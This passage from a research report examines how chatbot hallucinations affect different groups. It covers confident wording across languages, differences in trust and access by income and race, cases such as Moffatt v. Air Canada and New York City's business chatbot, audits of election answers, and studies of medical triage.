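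To measure the first factor, Rathi and colleagues gave models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and prompted them to indicate how certain they were. For the second, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in that language and 30 in English. For each question, they saw only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's answers.

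| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was almost 1.6 times the risk in English, because confident answers were wrong more often and readers relied on them more. French readers relied on confident wording least, but their risk was still greater than in English because confident answers in French were also wrong more often.

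GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese replies, in line with normal Japanese usage. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English, so hedging protected them less in Japanese. A phrase that English readers take as a warning may therefore seem merely polite in another language.

The formula assumes that people rely on confident wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. This is reasonable if they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but the participants never saw complete answers. The formula also gives the risk only for confidently worded replies, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English replies. Overreliance on them would therefore occur in about 3% of all its English replies.

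That lower figure leaves out plain statements such as "The answer is Tarawa". Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express certainty or doubt unless prompted, and that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A chatbot that expresses no doubt can therefore be believed even without words like "definitely".

The risk was much higher for a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, which the model did not officially support. Speakers of other poorly supported languages might also get frequent errors in confident wording, but the study included only languages with plenty of digital text.

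Most participants in these experiments did not come from marginalised groups. Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States, and Kim and colleagues recruited American adults with a good record on a paid research platform. Shekar and colleagues' participants were mainly aged 18 to 49 and may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Rathi and colleagues required advanced language skills. The experiments show that wording can mislead people in general, but not that it misleads marginalised people more than others.

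### Answers from an official host

A chatbot may seem more trustworthy when it is on the website of a hospital, an employer or a government office. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to this question. It includes no new experiment and finds that direct studies of such chatbots in real settings are rare.

The review separates three things that researchers often confuse: whether people suspect that an answer needs checking, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all the studies measured the effect on decisions, and few measured suspicion directly. If people accept a false answer from a hospital's chatbot, their decision alone doesn't show whether they trusted the answer completely or had doubts but no time to check.

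Blanchard and colleagues suggest that marketing a chatbot as reliable can weaken the suspicion that a warning is meant to create. This is plausible, but their review does not report how much the name of a chatbot's host adds to trust. In the data it does report, general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

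Shekar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on authority from another experiment, in which they told 100 people that medical answers came from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their true source. The label "doctor" made high-accuracy GPT-3 answers seem more trustworthy, but had no clear effect on low-accuracy ones. A trusted name may therefore not make every poor answer more trusted, although a label in a survey is a weak test of how people respond to the website of a hospital they already use.

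Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer even though another page on the airline's website had the correct information. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The case does not show how much the airline's name contributed to the customer's trust in the chatbot.

### Users who feel like experts

A chatbot may also make people overestimate their own knowledge. In April 2026, Kim, Yu and Yi proposed in *The LLM Fallacy* that people mistake work they did with a model for evidence of their own ability. A user makes a rough request, the model returns a polished answer, and after several rounds the user struggles to tell their own contributions from the model's. The user may then believe they can explain a subject or write in a language without the model.

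This is a theory, and the paper has no measurements of its own. It draws on earlier psychological research, including evidence that outside help can make people overconfident, but that research does not show how often chatbots have this effect. The proposed error can also occur without hallucinations, because people can overestimate their understanding of a correct answer.

If the theory is right, false answers could spread more easily. A volunteer who learns a false housing rule from a chatbot might later explain it to neighbours as something the volunteer knows. The neighbours would then hear it from a person they trust, with no sign that it came from a chatbot.

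## Which readers are misled and which can check

The experiments on wording show that confident answers can mislead people in general. Whether marginalised readers are easier to mislead depends on four factors: how often they ask chatbots serious questions, how far they trust the answers, how well they spot errors, and whether they can check with another source. A woman who rarely uses chatbots and distrusts them may still follow a wrong answer about chest pain if she can't afford a doctor. Surveys have measured chatbot use much better than the other three factors.

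### Who asks serious questions

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. They asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and how they expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a survey of another 3,488 adults that June. It counts people as health users if they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight reasons, such as finding the cause of symptoms. The table combines the two surveys.

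| | Ever use a chatbot | Use one for health | Expect AI to be good for them | Expect AI to be bad for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% | 28% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 33% | 22% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 48% | 34% | 24% |
| White | 46% | 29% | 21% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| Black | 49% | 35% | 20% | 26% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 56% | 41% | 20% |

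The gap by education was similar to the gap by income. Among college graduates, 44% used chatbots for health information, compared with 23% of people with a high-school education or less. On these figures, poorer and less educated Americans are less likely to get a false answer from a chatbot because fewer of them ask.

Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as white adults do, but are more likely to use them for some personal matters. In Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), 15% of Black adults and 13% of Hispanic adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 7% of white adults.

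The income gap depends partly on the survey question. In May 2026, KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, asked 2,480 adults how often they used "AI tools or chatbots" to find health information and advice. About three in ten did so at least monthly, with little variation by income or education. About 60% used them at least occasionally, whereas Pew counted only 34% of adults as health users a month later. Some KFF respondents may have counted the AI summaries in search results, which people can see without opening a chatbot.

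Income makes a bigger difference to why people ask AI about their health. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 32% of those with household incomes under $24,000 had turned to it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. A poor person may therefore be less likely to ask a chatbot about a lump, but more likely to ask it instead of a doctor.

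People without health insurance also rely on chatbots more for some purposes. In a poll of 1,343 adults in February and March, KFF (2026) found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. The poll found no such difference for physical health. Uninsured adults tend to be younger, which probably explains part of the difference in use for mental health. But Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that in another Pew survey, 11% of uninsured adults and 7% of insured adults often used AI for health information, and a difference remained after Pew accounted for age and income.

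Marginalised groups in Australia differ in how much they use generative AI, so it is risky to treat them as one. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025) uses a 2024 survey of more than 5,500 adults. The ADM+S Centre says the sample included people who had never used the internet. Among people who spoke another language at home, 58.8% had recently used generative AI, compared with 41.4% of those who spoke only English, 36.6% of First Nations people and 33.9% of disabled people. The index suggests that translation may attract speakers of other languages, although these speakers may also be younger or more often students than other Australians.

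American surveys provide little information about people who don't read English well. In May, KFF conducted only 73 of its 2,480 interviews in Spanish and the rest in English. Of the respondents, 13% said they were born in another country, but KFF's report does not compare their use of chatbots with other people's.

### Who is wary of AI

Some marginalised groups are the most wary of AI. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey of more than 700 Americans that oversampled transgender, nonbinary and disabled people and members of racial minorities. Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Transgender people were also more negative than cisgender people, disabled people more than nondisabled people, and cisgender women more than cisgender men. Among disabled people, those who were neurodivergent or had mental health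 conditions were particularly negative.

However, Black participants had more positive attitudes than white participants. Haimson suggests this may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to the technology, but the survey did not examine the reason. Pew's figures are partly consistent with this. Black and white adults were about equally likely to expect AI to be good for them, but fewer Black adults expected it to be bad for them, and more were unsure (27% compared with 18%). Lower-income adults were more negative than upper-income adults. We therefore can't assume that marginalised people are generally too trusting or generally on their guard.

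Haimson and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI by asking whether it would improve people's lives or work, whether people viewed it positively and whether they expected to use it. They did not ask whether people believed chatbots' answers. They connect the negative attitudes to harms such as facial recognition that misclassifies transgender people. Someone could object strongly to such misclassification and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a drug dose.

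People can also be wary of chatbots because of privacy. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, 75% of disabled people and 69% of nondisabled people preferred a human to a chatbot for technical support that involved sensitive information such as an account number. That preference would make sense even if the chatbot never made a mistake.

Surveys about trust in AI answers mostly compare users with non-users. In its March report, KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. The report gives no figures for trust by race or income. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that the effects of age and education on trust seemed neutral or inconsistent.

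### Whether wariness protects

Wary people seem to protect themselves mainly by not asking chatbots. In Pew's June survey, 21% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. Some of the excitement may come from using chatbots, but distrust does keep people away. When Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots why not, 45% said a major reason was that they distrusted the chatbots' accuracy. That is about 23% of all American adults.

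Wary readers accept fewer false answers from chatbots, but also fewer true ones, because general wariness doesn't help them tell the two apart. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. A reader who accepts 80% of them, without being able to tell which are right, accepts 72 true answers and eight false ones. A warier reader who accepts 40% accepts 36 true answers and four false ones. The warier reader may still be better off, since avoiding four false answers about drug doses could easily matter more than missing 36 true ones about recipes.

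How much a wary person loses by avoiding chatbots also depends on where they go instead. A person who asks a good doctor loses very little, but others may go to social media, which 40% of people with incomes of $40,000 or less use for health information at least monthly, according to KFF. These surveys did not measure whether what people found there was more accurate than the chatbot answers they avoided, so it is unclear whether avoiding chatbots leaves them better informed.

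People sometimes act on answers they don't fully trust. In the Gallup survey, Raynes and Maese found that only 4% of people who had recently used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days because of it. So at least ten of every 14 people who skipped a visit did not strongly trust the information. People who cannot afford a visit may act on an answer they only half believe.

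AI answers are also hard to avoid completely. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Haimson points out that employers and health services may require people to use AI systems they distrust. A transgender patient who refuses to use ChatGPT could still get an answer from a hospital's chatbot.

### Who notices errors

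Surveys can show who feels able to spot errors, but not necessarily who does spot them. KFF asked people how confident they were that they could tell whether health information from AI tools was true or false. 56% were at least somewhat confident, including 14% who were very confident. Confidence was higher among college graduates, younger adults and people with incomes of at least $90,000. It was also higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it less often or never (51%).

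College graduates may be more confident because they know more about health, or they may just be more overconfident. Participants in the experiments on wording were often confident in wrong answers, so overconfidence is hard to rule out. Less educated readers might be more careful with an answer if they know they can't judge it, but their lower confidence won't help them much if they are worse at spotting errors and have nobody to ask.

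Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of those had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. About 5% relied on intuition or common sense.

Some participants trusted ChatGPT less when more was at stake. One relied on it for everyday questions but would never trust it on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. That rule is sensible for someone who can get answers to important questions elsewhere. The study recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and email, so it probably missed many people with little schooling. It also relied on what participants remembered, so it could not capture errors they never noticed.

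Some evidence suggests that the skills needed for checking are unequally distributed. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index surveys people on a group of digital skills that includes knowing how to check whether online information is trustworthy. Older and disabled people scored particularly low on this group of skills. Because these are self-reported, general internet skills, the results don't show how many false chatbot answers disabled people would accept.

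A direct test would give the same true and false answers to people with different levels of education or literacy and count how many false ones each group accepted. The experiments on wording did not make this comparison. The experiment that compared languages tested only people with advanced skills in those languages, so we can learn little from it about people who struggle to read the answer. Neither these experiments nor the surveys establish the common and plausible assumption that less educated readers are worse at spotting chatbots' errors.

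### Who can reach a second source

There is better evidence of a disadvantage in checking an answer with someone else. In a May 2026 KFF poll, 16% of adults said they did not have a doctor or other medical provider they trusted to answer questions about their own health. The published total is not broken down by group, but the same poll gives some indication of who they were. Among people who used social media for health information, 25% of those with incomes under $40,000 said a major reason was the lack of a regular provider or the cost of seeing one, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $90,000 or more. Among these social media users, the figure was 29% for Hispanic adults, 23% for Black adults, 12% for white adults, and about 30% for uninsured adults and for LGBT adults.

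Those figures concern social media, but people who have no doctor to ask about a TikTok video can't check a chatbot's answer with one either. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice followed up with a professional. Uninsured, Black and Hispanic adults used AI for mental health advice more than others did. KFF does not report follow-up by race or insurance, and some people who didn't follow up may not have needed to.

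Cost is only one obstacle to checking. Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025), in *Disparities by design*, argue that poor internet access, language barriers and weak digital skills make it harder for people to verify information or look for other views. They also argue that past mistreatment can make people distrust official sources, as when medical racism leads Black patients to distrust public health advice. Someone who distrusts both the chatbot and the health agency may have no way to decide between them. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent health users had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored.

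*Disparities by design* is a commentary on scientific misinformation in general and contains no new data. Its most concrete evidence comes from a study of wildfire warnings in a disadvantaged part of southern California. Low-income Hispanic residents there often relied on television, text messages and conversations with doctors, but the information was often late or not in the language or format they preferred. The study shows that a correct source can exist without helping the people who need it, but not how often such people fail to catch a chatbot's mistake.

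The rest of the article is mostly a research agenda. Schirmer and colleagues propose, for instance, that researchers simulate the accounts of Spanish-speaking immigrants and poor rural users to see how much misinformation platforms recommend to each. They also suggest testing whether AI fact-checks work better when they acknowledge past injustices. These ideas are reasonable but have no results yet, and Schirmer and colleagues write that "we still know far too little" about whether AI is worsening existing inequalities. They also mention that AI could help by translating information, so a chatbot that misleads a Spanish speaker might also give them access to an English source that corrects the error.

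A quick search may not provide an independent check if the first result is another AI summary. Some obstacles to checking have nothing to do with education or income. A blind lawyer who has an AI tool read out a letter can't look at the page to see whether the tool got an amount right, and may not want to show a private letter to a neighbour.

### Recognising false claims about one's own group

Members of a marginalised group may be the best judges of some false claims about it. Llama 3 70B, for example, assumed that gender-affirming care had removed the need for an ultrasound. A transgender man who still has his ovaries would know that this is false in his case, but a hospital clerk might accept it. A Kurdish student is more likely than a student in Ohio to notice when a chatbot invents a Kurdish uprising.

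People notice when others describe their group wrongly. Schirmer and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of Black Americans reported coming across inaccurate portrayals in the media. But the survey result is about media coverage, so it doesn't show whether Black readers would notice more errors in a chatbot's answer than white readers would. To measure that, researchers would have to show both groups the same true and false statements. The true statements are necessary because a reader who rejects everything a chatbot claims about Black people would catch every error without being good at telling true claims from false ones.

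This advantage probably depends on the kind of claim. A deaf person learns from daily life which aids are useful, but a Black patient doesn't learn how much air healthy lungs should hold that way. When a chatbot repeats the old lung norms, a Black patient without medical training has no more reason to doubt them than a white patient has. Knowledge also varies within a group, and a wealthy Indian American may know very little about the lives of Dalits in Bihar.

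Members of a group can correct only the false statements they see, and such statements often go to outsiders. If an employer asks a chatbot about Roma people, the employer may be the only person who reads the answer. Community organisations could correct some of these statements for outsiders. According to Schirmer and colleagues, Latino and Asian groups in the United States have set up fact-checking websites and teams of volunteers, although the article doesn't report how many false claims they catch or how many outsiders read their corrections.

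## False advice on health, law, benefits and voting where other help is scarce

The harm a mistake causes, the third factor in the expected-loss formula, depends on the person as well as the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives two tenants the wrong deadline for answering an eviction claim, and both lose their flats. One has savings, pays a deposit and moves within a week, while the other has none, moves in with a relative two hours from work and may lose their job too.

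Some mistakes are also hard or impossible to reverse. An asylum seeker in the United States generally has to apply within a year of arriving. There are exceptions, but the applicant has to prove that one applies, and immigration courts do not provide a lawyer at public expense. Other losses, such as a vote that isn't counted because the ballot arrived late, are the same whatever the voter's income, so any extra burden on poorer voters has to come from the other parts of the formula.

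Bad advice about one problem can also make others worse. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public about vaccines, opioid addiction and violence by a partner. People who leave a violent partner, for example, may face danger, legal disputes and lack of money at the same time. The participants described harms they feared, not harms that had happened.

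### One wrong answer from question to consequence

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price to fly between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

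Moffatt had kept a screenshot and took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, 15 months after he asked the chatbot his question. The loss was reversible because it was money, the chatbot had an identifiable owner, and the tribunal was cheap enough to use for a small claim. Someone who had needed the money for rent might have lost much more while waiting. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot probably did not run on the kind of model used today.

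People without a lawyer can also bring false answers into court. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber, who had no lawyer, appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty for failing to report tax due on a property sale. She cited nine earlier decisions in favour of taxpayers. None of them existed, and the tribunal concluded that a system such as ChatGPT had invented them. It accepted that Harber had not known this, since a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied the cases. The tribunal rejected her appeal on its merits, so the invented cases probably did not decide the result.

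### New York City's business chatbot

In New York, a chatbot's false legal answers mostly threatened people who weren't using it. The city launched the chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, with a press release that promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". But when The Markup (2024), a news organisation that investigates technology, asked whether businesses could take their workers' tips or refuse cash, the chatbot said they could, although both are illegal in the city.

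The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for low-income tenants. A landlord who followed this advice might eventually pay a penalty, but the tenant would lose the flat first. The tenant could not catch the mistake, because only the landlord would have seen the answer.

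The city added a warning not to use its chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes, according to the local news organisation THE CITY (2024).

In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services more broadly, which made it relevant to people looking for benefits. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it often did not answer their questions. City staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to handle, and it had left 23 questions about government services unanswered, including five about childcare. When asked about cash assistance, it also replied that it had no information on the subject.

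Small differences in wording could affect whether people got a useful answer. When the auditors asked about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old", they got nothing useful, but when they changed this to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed reply. They concluded that the chatbot might work less well for people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. This is reasonable, but the auditors tried only a few phrasings themselves and did not compare groups of users.

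The city's technology office claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the figure for August 2025 as a share of all questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7%. Of the 70 ratings users gave over two months, 50 were negative. But users asked more than 2,200 questions in that time, and those who rated an answer may well have been the most annoyed.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February. Journalists and auditors have shown through tests that it gave false answers, but nobody appears to have documented a tenant, worker or business owner who lost money because of them.

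### Voting rules in English and Spanish

Election rules are a good test of chatbots because they differ between states, change often and have fixed deadlines. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots in June 2026. They asked 20 questions about each of ten American states, in English and Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions from voters, and five were leading ones based on false or disputed claims.

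On the ordinary questions, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete. Most of this gap of 16 percentage points arose because more of the Spanish answers were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for people without the required identification. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers differed less, at 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

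The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish. Even its Spanish score was higher than the English scores of four other models, which ranged from 61% to 66%. The weakest model, Meta's Muse Spark, fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish. Its scores are not fully comparable with the others because the researchers had to collect its answers by hand.

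Some errors would harm a voter much more than others. Arizona gave voters whose signatures officials could not verify five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, which in 2026 meant until Sunday 8 November. Five of the six chatbots gave the old limit of five business days, or Tuesday 10 November, in at least one language. A voter who relied on this and tried to fix the problem on Monday would have been too late, and their vote would not have counted. By contrast, all six chatbots wrongly claimed in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the date on the envelope was wrong or missing. A voter who believed this before posting the ballot would only have taken more care with the date.

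People also got better answers if they already knew what to ask. Utah asks postal voters for four digits from an identity document, but in 2026 officials could check the voter's signature instead if the digits were missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. This puts first-time voters at a disadvantage whatever language they ask in.

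The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The chatbots rejected false or misleading claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest this is because news organisations had already checked many of the claims.

These results probably overstate the national error rate, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once per model and language, and mostly used developers' interfaces instead of the public apps. Many Spanish-speaking voters can also ask in English. Still, every model did worse in Spanish, which would be unlikely if the gap were just random variation.

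In another test, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found a much higher error rate, with at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers it collected from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Its questions covered news and politics more broadly, so this figure cannot be compared with error rates for questions about how to vote. Anthropic told The Star that it would welcome a chance to review the data.

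Chatbots seem to have improved since 2024, when testers rated more than half of five models' election answers inaccurate, according to PBS News. One of those errors concerned people with felony convictions, who often have trouble voting. Proof News found that GPT-4 wrongly implied that those in Nevada had to go through a process to get their voting rights back. People who believed this might never have tried to vote, and nothing would have alerted them to the mistake.

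More recently, States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were becoming more accurate. But it also found that fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 referred voters to the state's official election website. OpenAI has since announced a partnership with the non-profit Democracy Works to display reliable voting information from autumn 2026.

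None of these audits followed real voters, so they do not show how many people missed a deadline or stayed at home because of a chatbot.

### Health decisions by ordinary people

A chatbot that can diagnose a condition correctly can still leave its user no better informed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the patient might have and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search.

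When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their own methods as for people who used the models. The two groups' choices of care did not differ significantly, and most people in both chose wrongly.

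Information got lost in two places. First, people often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, people did not reliably pick out the correct suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the share rose only to 39% in people's final lists.

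Similar questions could also get opposite answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model in almost the same words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, so nobody was harmed, and all three models are now old. The sample also resembled the British population, which has access to a public health service. Newer models may ask better questions, but a patient who cannot describe symptoms clearly, or must describe them in a second language, could still have the first problem.

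### The dispute over emergency advice

In a KFF poll that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer can delay urgent care or lead to a visit the patient does not need. An unnecessary visit is less dangerous, but someone without insurance may have to pay for it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as race and sex, and collected 960 recommendations. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough, usually to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 cases that patients could have managed at home.

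The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service never underestimated the urgency. The rate across all emergencies could therefore be much lower.

The advice did not change significantly with the patient's race or sex, or when the patient mentioned a lack of insurance or transport. It was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. The same advice can also be less useful to someone without the means to follow it.

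Some researchers objected that the test was too much like an exam. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, using only the information in the message, and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tried 17 similar cases of their own. Five models did 6.4 points better when the messages were written as a patient might write them and the models could answer freely. For one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely.

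They then gave the 60 original cases to six models and got a different result. The table shows how often the models' advice was within the acceptable range and how often it was not urgent enough in the four emergency cases.

| Format | Acceptable, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam format | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

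Free answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies, so the exam format does not simply exaggerate failures. But the 50% is hard to interpret because all of these answers recommended same-day care, which the scale counted as too slow. Many also told patients to go to an emergency department if they had certain further symptoms, which a chatbot could ask about in a real conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Their results show that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format, but not which format is closest to real use.

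The disputed answers may matter most to people with no regular doctor. If a chatbot tells someone with severe asthma to see a doctor the same day, that person may be safe if they can get an appointment that afternoon, but may otherwise wait until the next morning. They are unlikely to be able to tell from the chatbot's stated confidence that the advice may be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency had high confidence ratings, but so did 95.6% of answers overall.

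Studies of deployed systems are more reassuring, although they include older symptom checkers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found that between 2% and 17.2% of recommendations were not urgent enough. None of the studies it reviewed reported a serious injury or death caused by the tools' advice. Small studies could easily miss serious harm because it is rare, but these results do not support the claim that every underestimate of urgency leads to an injury.

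### Compared with what?

Perhaps the best objection to all these findings is that they compare chatbots with correct answers, while many people would otherwise get no answer. A chatbot that gets 12% of voting questions wrong may still be better for people than a voter guide they don't read. Stanford Impact Labs points out that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use existing voter guides.

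Some evidence suggests that chatbots can benefit voters. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues became better informed, about as much as people who used search engines. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used a chatbot based on vetted sources reported a stronger intention to vote, but the experiment did not measure whether they voted.

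The clearest benefit for marginalised groups comes from a chatbot that helps people in England refer themselves for mental health treatment. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (2024), Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues studied 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that did not. At the services with the chatbot, referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and 179% among nonbinary people. The study was observational, and several researchers worked for the company that makes the chatbot. The chatbot mainly collected information for referrals, so it had little opportunity to give false medical advice.

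The objection is weaker where people have a reasonable alternative. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people who mostly searched the web identified conditions better than people who used a chatbot. Someone who can't afford a doctor can usually still search the web, so it is often wrong to compare a chatbot with "no help at all". That comparison fits better when a person needs help with a form or a letter, or can't read the language of the official website.

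A chatbot could also help every group on average and still widen the gap between them. Suppose 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Spanish speakers qualify for a benefit with a deadline, and 30% of each group would apply in time without help. Among those who get the right information from a chatbot, 50% apply in time, but nobody who gets the wrong deadline does. The error rates in the table are the shares of outdated or inaccurate election answers in the two languages, and the other numbers are invented.

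| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Get the wrong deadline | 120 (12%) | 180 (18%) |
| Apply in time without the chatbot | 300 | 300 |
| Apply in time with the chatbot | 440 | 410 |
| Miss out because of the chatbot | 36 | 54 |

Both groups are better off with the chatbot, but the Spanish speakers gain less, and more of them lose a benefit they would have received without it. A study would leave out these 90 people if it reported only the average gain, and would leave out the net gain of 250 successful applications if it counted only false answers.

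A fair comparison would therefore recruit people who have little access to doctors, lawyers or advisers, and randomly offer some of them a chatbot while the others use whatever they have now. It would measure whether people received the benefit, met the deadline or got treatment in time, rather than whether the answers were accurate. It would also report results separately for each language and income group, and give the number of people who ended up worse off as well as the average gain.

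## False statements that officials and professionals put on record

A language model can also harm people who never use it. A social worker might record a visit to a family, have software write up the conversation, and sign the notes. If the software adds something nobody said, the family may never find out. The next reader will see a professional's record, so the false statement will have the institution's authority as well as expert-sounding wording.

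A disabled person who distrusts AI and avoids chatbots can still end up with an invented sentence in their care assessment.

An error can enter or survive at each step between the conversation and an appeal.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Long pauses, noise or several people talking at once | The people in the room |
| Transcript | Words that nobody spoke | Anyone who compares it with the recording |
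| Summary | Invented, altered or missing details | Anyone who compares it with the transcript |
| Signature | The professional approves an error | The professional, from memory or their own notes |
| Decision | An official relies on the error | The official, if other evidence contradicts it |
| Appeal | A tribunal treats the record as reliable | The person concerned, if they have seen the record |

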